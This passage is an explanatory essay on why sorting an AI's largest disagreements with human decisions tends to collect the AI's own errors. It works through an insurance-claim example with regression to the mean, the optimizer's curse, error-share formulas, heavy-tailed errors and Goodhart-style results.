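# Why selecting an AI's largest disagreements with humans selects for its errors

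## What a disagreement between an AI and a human contains

An AI that can do a person's job can also check that person's work. The AI answers every case the person has already decided, and someone then looks for human mistakes in the cases where the two answers differ most. Psychologists have long compared people with predictive models, and economists now do the same with judges, doctors and managers (Rambachan, 2022, *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*). But a large difference can come from an error by either the AI or the human. Sorting by the size of the difference therefore gathers the AI's worst errors along with the human's, and a reader who assumes the AI is correct will overestimate its accuracy.

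Suppose an insurer has 10,000 settled car claims, and for each one an adjuster inspected the car and estimated the repair cost. The insurer gives an AI the photographs and file for each claim, asks it for a second estimate, and sends a reviewer the 50 claims where the two estimates differ most. On one of these, the adjuster estimated $2,000 and the AI estimated $5,000.

The *gap* on a case is the AI's answer minus the human's, here $3,000. A *flag* is a case that someone puts forward as a probable human mistake because the AI disagrees. The AI's *apparent edge* is the improvement from switching to its answer, calculated as if that answer were the truth, which here is the full $3,000. Its *true edge* is the improvement measured against what the repair actually cost.

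### Where a gap comes from

Suppose first that every claim has one true cost and that each side misses it by some amount. The truth then drops out of the subtraction:

gap = (truth + AI's error) − (truth + human's error) = AI's error − human's error

If an AI's estimate is $3,000 higher than an adjuster's, the AI's may be $3,000 too high, the adjuster's may be $3,000 too low, or the gap may be a mixture of both errors. We can't tell which from the gap alone.

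The reviewer hopes to find human error, and there is plenty of it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, concluded that a key problem with judges' decisions is that they respond to noise as if it were signal. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error of a person who labels data into the difficulty of the item, the person's own stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. These affect the gaps between the human's and the AI's figures in different ways. An adjuster who always guesses low will produce many moderate gaps in one direction, while a bad afternoon produces one or two strange figures. A hard item may mislead the AI in the same way as the human, and then the errors cancel and the gap stays small, so a list of the largest gaps also misses the mistakes the two share.

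An AI's error in an individual case can be large even when the AI is good on average. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that used two scoring models that were similar in aggregate. The models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles (tenths of the ranking), and the average difference was about one and a half deciles. When two scores differ, at least one is wrong. Comparing the same admissions decisions with each model's scores would therefore produce two different lists of suspect decisions.

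A disagreement can also contain *private information*, meaning facts the human had when deciding and the AI did not. The adjuster may have looked under the car and seen a bent axle that no photograph shows. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a small model of this, in which an outcome is the sum of a recorded factor X, an unrecorded factor U and some noise. The algorithm has only X but uses it precisely, while the expert sees both factors but registers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert knows something that no algorithm could work out from X.

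Alur and colleagues also devised a test for such knowledge. It pairs cases whose recorded data nearly match, swaps the experts' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and checks whether the swapped decisions fit the outcomes worse than the real ones did. If the experts had used nothing beyond the record, swapping should make almost no difference. The researchers applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians' decisions carried information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

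College advising provides examples of the missing facts. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked alongside an algorithmic early-warning system. It estimates that two-thirds of their interventions were plausibly targeted using context outside the algorithm's data. The advisers' notes mention personal circumstances, money troubles and career goals. The statistical condition behind the estimate is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. When a human has facts that the AI lacks, the AI's answer can be wrong as a result. If only the adjuster knows that a car needs a new axle, the AI's repair estimate is too low by the price of the axle. An adjuster who uses such facts well will differ most from the AI on the claims where they matter most, so an audit that sorts claims by the size of the gap will put those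 claims at the top.

A gap can also reflect a difference in goals. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes wanting something different from wanting the same thing but choosing noisily, although the two look alike from outside. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found a difference in goals among judges in Virginia, who received a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. The judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, consistent with a long practice of treating youth as a reason for less blame. In simulations, full compliance with the algorithm's recommendations raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. An auditor who sorted those decisions by gap would find many young defendants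 near the top and might conclude that judges cannot predict crime. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

Rambachan shows that if every characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge values, no pattern of release decisions can establish a prediction mistake. The same is true if nothing limits what detained defendants might have done if released. A researcher has to assume something about the judge's goals, for instance that a defendant's record of missed court dates matters only as evidence of risk, before concluding from the data that the judge made such a mistake.

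Some questions have no single right answer. Chew and colleagues let the "true" label differ from person to person, as it may when people judge whether a post is hate speech. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to individual judges and found two who disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Where they disagreed, any answer from an AI would contradict at least one of them. Sometimes the AI and the human are answering different questions. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions of reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail and sentencing.

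### Regression to the mean

None of this would bias the reviewer's picture much if the 50 claims were drawn at random, because the adjusters' errors and the AI's would appear in their usual proportions. The problem comes from selecting the largest disagreements, an effect statisticians have understood since Francis Galton's work in the nineteenth century.

Any measurement mixes something real with some luck. The people with the top scores on a test are generally good at the subject, but they also had more than their share of luck that day. On a second test, their ability is the same but their luck is new, so on average they score closer to the middle. This effect, called regression to the mean, requires only an imperfect correlation between the two tests. It also occurs in reverse, so people picked for their high scores on the second test will have done less well on the first.

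Measurement errors roughly cancel across a whole group, but not in a subgroup chosen for its extreme scores. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) explains that researchers go wrong by assuming the errors cancel in both. He simulated 200 people's scores on two measures with a correlation of 0.28. The quarter who scored highest on one measure averaged 1.22 standard deviations above the mean on it, but only 0.33 above on the other. The expected distance from the mean on the second measure is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation, which here gives 0.34.

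Biologists had the same problem when they checked gene-activity readings by remeasuring only the genes with the most striking results. *A methodology for global validation of microarray experiments* found that this strategy gave less accurate and less precise answers, and attributed this to regression to the mean. If the insurer ran a second AI, with errors independent of the first one's, on the 50 flagged claims, it should likewise expect the new gaps to be smaller on average.

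### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows how this kind of selection affects someone choosing among options. Suppose an executive has estimates of what several projects are worth and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, because a project is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

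Their simplest example has three projects, all truly worth zero, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an executive who picks that project overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

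The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this were wrong because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures, which show a larger and more persistent effect. When the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the executive picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54. The overestimate nearly vanishes, at 0.07, only when the values are three standard deviations apart.

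The winner's curse is an older version of this curse, found in auctions. When an item is worth the same to every bidder, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) treats both curses as instances of regression to the mean, and warns that a procedure that optimizes against a predictive model can systematically exploit the model's errors.

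### When the options are cases

In the insurer's audit, the claims correspond to the projects. The reviewer treats the gap on each claim as an estimate of the adjuster's error and looks at the claims with the largest gaps.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 10,000 adjusters' figures were exactly right and the AI's errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500. The average gap between the AI's figure and the adjuster's, ignoring its sign, would be about $400, while the 50 largest gaps would average about $1,550. A reviewer who trusted the AI would attribute 50 serious mistakes, totaling about $77,500, to the adjusters when the AI had made all of them.

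Real adjusters also make mistakes, and people sort by gap because it finds those too. Most of the largest gaps arise when the adjuster and the AI err in opposite directions, for example when the adjuster's estimate is somewhat too low and the AI's is somewhat too high. The reviewer will then often find that the adjuster made a mistake, but a smaller one than the gap suggested. The more widely the AI's errors spread compared with the adjuster's, the smaller the adjuster's share of the gap tends to be.

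*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a variant similar to the audit, in which someone makes a long series of choices between two options, each with an estimated payoff. If they always take the option with the higher estimate and then average the estimates for the options taken, they will overstate the value of the whole series. Gelman stresses that the choices themselves need not be bad, but the forecast of their results is too high. The insurer is in a worse position. For each claim, it can keep the adjuster's figure or switch to the AI's, and if it scores both options by the AI's figure, switching can never look like a loss.

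Picking the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by random amounts of up to about 20, and one of them is labeled 60. Anyone who goes by the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50. An AI's errors are uneven in the same way, larger on unusual cars and poor photographs, so a list of its largest disagreements with humans will contain a disproportionate share of the claims it handles worst.

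### Three questions about a flag

A reviewer with 50 flags can ask who was right more often, how large the human mistakes were, or how much the insurer would gain by following the AI. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another. For the claim with estimates of $2,000 and $5,000, the final repair bill determines how the answers differ.

| Final bill | Adjuster's error | AI's error | Gain from switching to the AI |
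|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 | $3,000 | −$3,000 |
| $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| $6,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

In every row, the gap between the two estimates is $3,000, and so is the AI's apparent advantage. With a bill of $3,000, the adjuster made a mistake, but following the AI would have doubled it. With a bill of $4,000, the AI was closer, but following it would have reduced the error by only $1,000, a third of the gap. If the insurer counts error in dollars, the gain from following the AI can never exceed the gap. The adjuster's error can, as in the last row, where both estimates were too low.

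For yes-or-no decisions, the first question can be answered by measuring *flag precision*, the share of flags in which the human was wrong and the AI right. High precision does not guarantee a gain when mistakes differ in size. Suppose that switching to the AI's estimate reduces the error by $500 on each of 40 flags, but increases it by $3,000 on each of ten others, where the adjuster had seen something the camera had not captured. The AI was closer on four out of five flags, but following it on all 50 increases the insurer's total error by $10,000.

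Rambachan's study of New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, shows the same separation in real decisions. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court, and they made them on defendants whose predicted risk was very low or very high. The study scored decisions by weighing missed court dates against the number of people detained. Letting an algorithm decide only the very low-risk and very high-risk cases did at least as well as these judges had, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. When the algorithm made all of their decisions, the worst-case result was up to 25% below the judges' own under some weightings.

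## How much of a large disagreement is the AI's own error

How much of a disagreement comes from the AI depends on the human's accuracy as well as its own. Yes-or-no questions show this most simply. Suppose an AI answers 95% of them correctly and a human 90%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the AI is no more likely to go wrong on the questions the human got wrong. The two disagree only when exactly one of them is mistaken:

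- The human alone is wrong in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases.
- The AI alone is wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases.

The AI and humans disagree in 14% of cases. The AI is wrong in 4.5/14, or 32%, of those disagreements, compared with 5% of all cases.

Flag precision is therefore 68%. A reviewer who assumed the AI was always right would estimate the human's error rate at 14% and expect switching to the AI to eliminate it. Switching actually lowers the error rate from 10% to 5%, so the apparent improvement of 14 percentage points is nearly three times the true improvement of 5.

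If the same AI checks a more careful person, who is right 98% of the time, the AI is at fault in 72% of their disagreements. If the two are equally accurate, each is at fault in half of their disagreements, whether both are right 60% of the time or 99%. The same tool's flags can therefore be useful in one department and misleading in another where people are more accurate.

### Numerical answers

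With numerical answers, the gap d is the AI's error e_A minus the human's error e_H. Assume that both errors are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_H, and that they are independent of each other and of the truth. The variance of the gap (the square of its standard deviation) is then σ_A² + σ_H². The best prediction of the AI's error from the gap is d times the covariance of the two, which is σ_A², divided by the variance of d:

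expected AI error = λd, where λ = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_H²)

The *error share* λ is the fraction of a gap d that is, on average, the AI's own error. The rest, (1 − λ)d, is on average the human's error.

Because the formula squares the typical errors, an AI whose typical error is half the human's contributes a fifth of the gap on average, not a third. If the insurer's AI were that accurate, then on the claim where the adjuster estimated $2,000 and the AI $5,000, the AI's estimate would be $600 too high on average, and the best estimate of the repair bill would be $4,400.

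The gain from switching to the AI can be measured as the human's squared error minus the AI's. Since the human's error equals e_A − d,

gain = (e_A − d)² − e_A² = d² − 2d·e_A

Replacing e_A with its expected value, λd, gives a true edge of (1 − 2λ)d². A reviewer who takes the AI's answer as the truth sets e_A to zero and gets an apparent edge of d².

Take σ_A = 1 and σ_H = 2, so that λ is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the gap is about 2.24. In the 1% of cases where the AI's answer is furthest above the human's, the gap averages 5.96, of which 1.19 is the AI's error and 4.77 the human's. The AI is closer to the truth whenever its error is less than half the gap. At a gap of 5.96, its error has a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Half the gap is 2.98, two standard deviations above that mean, so the AI is closer about 98% of the time. Yet the true edge at that gap is 21.3 and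 the apparent edge 35.5, so the true edge is only 60% of the apparent one. (In plain distance instead of squares, the figure is 59%.)

A spot check of these flags would reassure the reviewer, because the AI would be closer than the human to the truth on nearly all of them. But anyone who then accepted the AI's apparent advantage would overstate the improvement by two-thirds.

Sorting cases by gap leaves the 60% unchanged but selects cases with larger overstatements. Over all cases, the apparent edge averages 5 and the true edge averages 3, so the average overstatement is 2. At a gap of 5.96, the overstatement is 14.

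If the AI and the human are equally accurate, λ is one-half and the true edge is zero at every gap. If both have errors with a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% of gaps average 7.5, and a gap of that size has an apparent edge of 57. Following the AI on those cases would still be no better than choosing between the two by coin toss. If the AI is less accurate than the human, following it does harm, and the expected harm grows with the square of the gap.

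These formulas assume that neither the AI nor the humans consistently score too high or too low. A constant bias on either side shifts every gap by the same amount, and the gaps alone don't show which side is biased. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten exam submissions that human examiners had already marked. In the first round of grading, the AI's total scores were higher on average in all four comparisons with the official marks. The researchers describe the AI as too generous because they treat the official marks as the reference. Without a reference, the same scores could mean that the examiners were too strict.

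### Errors that the AI and the human share

Independence is often a poor assumption. An AI that learned from adjusters' past estimates may have picked up their habits, and a confusing case can mislead both. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the error share becomes

λ = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

and the true edge is still (1 − 2λ)d².

The same formula appears in research on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study someone who cares about a goal but has to select on a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. An audit fits this description if the goal is the human's mistake, the measure is the gap and the discrepancy is the AI's error. With normal distributions, they find that the expected goal grows in proportion to the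 measure, with a coefficient that corresponds to 1 − λ.

With σ_A = 1 and σ_H = 2 as before, correlation changes the results as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Error share λ | Standard deviation of the gap | True edge as a share of apparent edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.26 | 2.49 | 48% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 1.95 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.34 | 167% |

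At a correlation of 0.5, the human's error equals the AI's error plus an independent error of the human's own. The AI's error is common to both, so it cancels out of their disagreement. The disagreement then consists entirely of the human's independent error, even though the AI is as far from the truth as before.

At higher correlations λ is negative, which means the human's mistake is on average larger than the gap. The insurer's claim with a final bill of $6,000 was an example, since both estimates were too low.

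Shared errors make the flags more reliable here only because the AI is more accurate than the human. If the two are equally accurate, λ is one-half at any correlation below 1. If the AI is less accurate, shared errors raise λ. Correlation also hides more of the human's mistakes by shrinking the disagreements. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical gap is 40% smaller than with independent errors.

Using the formula requires a value for ρ, and forecasters have found such correlations hard to estimate. They face the same problem when they average two forecasts, because the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI a weight of 1 − λ and the human a weight of λ. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, Bates and Granger suggested in 1969 that forecasters weight each forecast by its past performance and ignore the correlations. In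 later tests, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to account for them.

### Occasional large errors

Only about one in 16,000 normally distributed errors lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. An AI can make large errors more often than that, for instance if it occasionally reads a figure from the wrong line of a file. Errors that are usually small, but are very large more often than they would be under a normal distribution, are called *heavy-tailed*.

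Suppose the AI's error has a standard deviation of 1 in 98% of cases and 10 in the other 2%, and nobody knows in advance which cases are in the 2%. The human's errors are still normal with a standard deviation of 2. The AI is still more accurate overall, with a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of √(0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100) = 1.73, against 2 for the human.

In an ordinary case the error share is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and in a bad case it is 100/(100 + 4) = 0.96. The reviewer can't see which kind a case is, but the size of the gap helps to estimate it. A gap of 8 is very rare in ordinary cases, where the gap has a standard deviation of 2.24, but common in bad cases, where the standard deviation is 10.2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case is bad is 2% at a gap of 4, 12% at a gap of 6 and 66% at a gap of 8. Averaging the two error shares with these weights gives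 the values in the table. Its last column repeats the earlier example, in which the AI's standard deviation is always 1.

| Gap | Error share λ | Human's expected mistake | True edge as a share of apparent edge | AI closer to the truth | AI closer, if it had no bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 4.2 | 42% | 87% | 98% |
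| 7 | 0.45 | 3.9 | 11% | 69% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 2.4 | −41% | 35% | over 99% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.0 | −78% | 11% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −90% | 3% | over 99% |

The AI and the human have equal average squared error when they disagree by about 7.2, and the human has the lower error at larger gaps. Between gaps of about 7.2 and 7.6, the AI is still closer to the truth more often than not, but its misses are so much larger that following it increases the average squared error.

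In an audit of 10,000 claims with errors like these, about 200 would be bad cases for the AI. The 50 largest gaps would all be above roughly 11.7, and almost all would come from those 200 claims. The insurer's AI would be more accurate than its adjusters overall, but the adjuster would be closer to the truth on almost all of those 50 claims.

This cannot be detected from overall accuracy. Putting the two root-mean-square errors, 1.73 and 2, into the formula for normal errors gives an error share of 0.43 at every gap. That is twice the correct value at a gap of 4 and less than half of it at a gap of 10.

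The AI's errors can have heavy tails just because some cases are harder than others. If its errors on each case are normally distributed but their spread varies from case to case, the errors taken together have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A reviewer who could tell which cases were hard could discount the disagreements on those cases. *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model* (Zhou, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the related problem of finding wrong values in a dataset. It lists three reasons why a model's prediction may be far from a recorded value: the record is wrong, the model has seen too few similar cases, or the outcome is inherently hard to predict.

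Zhou and colleagues therefore divided each gap by an estimate of the model's uncertainty from the last two causes. In an artificial dataset with 27 planted errors, ranking by the adjusted gap found 19 of them, compared with 6 for the raw gap. This was a single example, built so that the uncertainty varied widely. The adjustment also relies on the model's uncertainty being high where its errors are large, so it would not help when the model confidently misreads something.

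### What happens as the gap grows

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. It treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and examines how the average true quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. In an audit, the human's mistake corresponds to true quality, and the gap between the AI's and the human's judgments corresponds to the score.

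One of their theorems covers subexponential errors, a strictly defined kind of heavy-tailed error. When the sum of two such errors is very large, a single extreme value is nearly always responsible. If quality and error are independent and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, the average quality of the selected answers eventually returns to the average of all answers as the threshold rises. In an audit, the human's expected mistake among the very largest gaps would fall back to its average over all cases. If the human doesn't lean either way, that average is zero, so the expected gap would be entirely AI error.

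The shape of the tail explains why. When it is very flat, an AI error of 100 is barely rarer than one of 98, so a human mistake of 2 hardly improves a case's chance of reaching a gap of 100. The cases that reach it therefore contain an ordinary mixture of human errors. When the tail is thin, an AI error of 100 is far rarer than one of 98, so most cases that reach the threshold include a human mistake that widened the gap. Another theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that for thin tails, such as the normal curve's, the expected human mistake in the cases selected grows without limit as the threshold rises, if the errors are independent and human mistakes have no upper limit.

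Under the second result, the human's expected mistake can still grow with the gap while the AI's grows faster. This happens when both errors are normal and the AI is less accurate. The 98/2 example is technically thin-tailed too, because it mixes two normal curves. At gaps far beyond those in the table, the human's expected mistake starts to rise again, but at only 4% of the rate at which the gap grows.

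*Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) describes the same contrast in another setting, where an extreme observation may come from a single big jump or from a "cooperative deviation", in which several moderate departures add up. If the AI's and the human's errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a gap of 6 most likely combines an AI error of 1.2 in one direction with a human error of 4.8 in the other. That split is about two and a half times as likely as a human error of 6 with no AI error, and nearly two million times as likely as an AI error of 6 with no human error.

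The human's errors can have heavy tails as well. An adjuster who sometimes types $20,000 instead of $2,000 produces very large gaps that are true flags. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares a goal with the discrepancy between that goal and its measure when both follow power laws, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls only as a power of that value. Among the highest scores, the measure tracks the goal almost perfectly if the discrepancy has the thinner tail, but the two become negatively correlated if it has the thicker tail. In the 98/2 example, suppose the human's errors also had a standard deviation of 10 in a random 2% of cases. The error share at a gap of 12 would then be about 0.49, and the largest gaps would be about equally likely to come from the AI's error or the human's.

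El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scores falls toward zero as the cutoff rises, but very slowly. In the first worked example, the correlation between the gap and the human's mistake is 0.89 over all cases and 0.53 within the 1% of cases with the largest gaps. The flags in that 1% are still good, but their order is a weaker guide to which human mistake is worst.

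They suggest a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law. With a correlation of 0.99 between the two, choosing less than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and choosing only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derive this for a goal with an upper limit, so it is not a general threshold. In their simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings. The setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

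Most of these theorems assume that the AI's errors are independent of the human's, and Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. They give an example with no heavy tails in which selection still fails. Restated for an audit, the AI is exactly right whenever the human is off by more than one unit, and has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 whenever the human is within one unit. The largest gaps then come almost entirely from cases the human got nearly right, and the human's expected mistake stays below one unit however large the gap. An AI that makes errors on cases people find easy could behave somewhat like this.

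Whether AI errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly close to normally distributed, though one set of results on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that those models' errors are thin-tailed. But the researchers measured scores, not errors, and reward scores are very different from repair estimates or diagnoses.

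### Two sources in conflict

Bayesian statisticians reached similar conclusions decades earlier by asking what to believe when two sources of information contradict each other. The sources are usually new data and prior knowledge, but they could also be an AI's estimate and an adjuster's. With normal distributions, the best estimate is always a compromise that lies a fixed fraction of the way from the adjuster's estimate to the AI's, however far apart they are. If the AI's estimate is absurdly high, the compromise is therefore absurd too.

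Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the remedy to Bruno de Finetti, who noticed the problem in 1961, and Dennis Lindley, who described in 1968 how heavy-tailed distributions make conclusions less sensitive to outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid found conditions under which a distant enough observation loses all influence, and in 1979 O'Hagan gave conditions that were easier to check. Roughly, when two sources conflict, the one with the heavier tail loses influence, because an extreme value from that source is the more plausible explanation of the conflict.

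The 98/2 example behaves this way over the range in the table. The best estimate of the truth is the human's answer plus the human's expected mistake. This estimate is 4.2 units from the human's answer when the AI differs by 6, but only 0.5 units from it when the AI differs by 10. A reviewer should therefore revise an adjuster's figure less when the AI differs by 10 than when it differs by 6.

O'Hagan later used "credence" to mean how much we believe a source when it conflicts with another. The faster the tails of a source's distribution thin out, the higher its credence. Variance ordinarily determines how much weight a source gets, but credence matters more in a serious conflict. An AI can have a smaller variance than a human but lower credence. Andrade and O'Hagan also show that credences add up when independent observations agree, so if a second adjuster independently arrives at the first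 one's figure, it is much harder for the AI's figure to outweigh theirs.

Later work extended these results. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, used the same strict kind of heavy tail as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed the field and warned that its results did not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. The theory is better established for a single unknown quantity with two estimates, as in the insurer's audit.

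### How precision changes with the gap

An auditor can look for these patterns in real cases. The method is to sort cases into bands by the size of the gap, find out the truth for a random sample from each band, and calculate how often the AI was closer. With normal errors and no lean on either side, the answer is

share of cases where the AI is closer = Φ((½ − λ)|d| / s)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and s is the standard deviation of the AI's error at a given gap (0.89 in the first worked example). At tiny gaps the share is always about 50%. From there it rises steadily if the AI is the more accurate, stays level if the two are equally accurate, and falls steadily if the AI is worse. A rise followed by a fall suggests an AI that is usually better but occasionally far off.

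An auditor needs narrow bands for the largest gaps. In the 98/2 example, the AI is closer in about 82% of cases with gaps between 2 and 4, and in about 80% of all cases with gaps above 4. An auditor with only those two bands would see almost no change, although the AI is closer in only 11% of cases at a gap of 9. Following the AI on every case with a gap above 4 would increase the total squared error, even though the AI is closer in most of them. Only about 1% of cases have gaps beyond the break-even point of 7.2, so an auditor may need to sample that region heavily to detect the drop in the AI's accuracy.

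Demand forecasting comes close to a real test of which side is wrong in a large disagreement. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies, where planners could change the figure a statistical program had produced. The paper divided the changes into four groups by size. The largest changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Anyone who had flagged the largest changes as probable mistakes would have picked the ones that tended to help most.

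Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes nerve, so planners make one only when they have reliable information the program lacks. But the planners saw the program's figure before choosing their own and could leave it alone if they had no particular reason to differ, so large gaps arose mostly when someone felt strongly. An adjuster who has never seen the AI's estimate can differ from it widely without any such reason, so the pattern may not hold in that case.

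The direction of the gap also mattered. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and at the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and confirmed that upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, especially large ones. It also found only weak evidence that the planners made good use of information the program lacked, which counts against nerve and private knowledge as the main explanation. Because direction matters, an auditor should calculate precision separately for positive and negative gaps, since combining them could hide a failure on one side.

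The retailer's figures show how the test can go wrong. Fildes and Goodwin scored the planners as if they were predicting the most likely sales, but the planners had often been estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Scored this way, their upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, which made them look like very poor forecasters.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can have the AI answer the same cases again. If the human's answers stay fixed and the largest gaps shrink, some of each gap came from the AI. Pathak and colleagues had the AI regrade their physics exams with revised instructions, hiding both the official marks and its first-round scores. The share of question parts on which the AI and the examiners differed by more than one point fell from 13% to 7%, and agreement improved most where the first-round gaps had been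 larger. Regression to the mean would have shrunk the largest gaps somewhat in any second reading. The researchers had also written the new instructions after studying where the AI departed from the official marks, which may have pulled its scores toward the examiners' even where the examiners were wrong. A repeat run also can't expose an error that the AI makes every time.

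## Simulations in which the true answer is known

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true answers and hides them from the AI. An insurer could invent 10,000 repair costs, add one set of random errors to produce the adjusters' estimates and another to produce the AI's, and sort the claims by the difference between the two estimates. The AI's true advantage over the adjusters is then known exactly, so any apparent advantage beyond it is an overestimate. If the experimenter sets the true advantage to zero, any advantage the AI appears to have is false.

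### Placements that could not help

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports a test of this kind on refugee resettlement. US agencies decide where many newly arrived refugees will live. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in every location, then choosing the placements with the highest total predicted employment. Narges Ahani and colleagues proposed a similar system in 2021. The two teams estimated that their systems would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

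Neither team could observe this gain, because no one can see how a refugee who settled in one city would have done in another. Both teams estimated the missing outcomes using the same model that had picked the placements. If we treat the agency's placements as the human's answers, a gain calculated this way is an apparent edge.

The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the outcomes of the new decisions came from a model. Of those 53, 35 used the same model that was used to choose the decisions, and the rest used another model of the same family. Nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none accounted for the optimization.

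Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees with the same mix of ages, education and origins as in the 2018 data and assigned them at random to 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. Some people did better everywhere and some locations were better for everyone, but nobody was especially suited to a particular location. Each location took a fixed number of refugees, so moving one person to a better location meant moving someone else out of it, and the expected number of jobs was the same under any placement.

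The researchers trained models on 33,000 of these refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others, and repeated the exercise 250 times. With the 2018 team's method, the reported gain in employment was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, but the ranking of the three changed with the simulation's settings.

They also tried a check that Ahani's team had used, grading the placements with models retrained on random resamples of the data. This removed most of the false gain for one type of model, reduced it for another and left it unchanged for the third.

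### Four defenses and why they can fail

Researchers who grade decisions with a model usually defend the practice in one or more of four ways:

- The model is accurate on new cases, stable when retrained, and well calibrated.
- The past decisions were random, so the people who received each one are comparable.
- The model is well specified, meaning that its family of formulas includes the true one.
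- One part of the data trains the model that chooses, and a separate part trains the model that grades.

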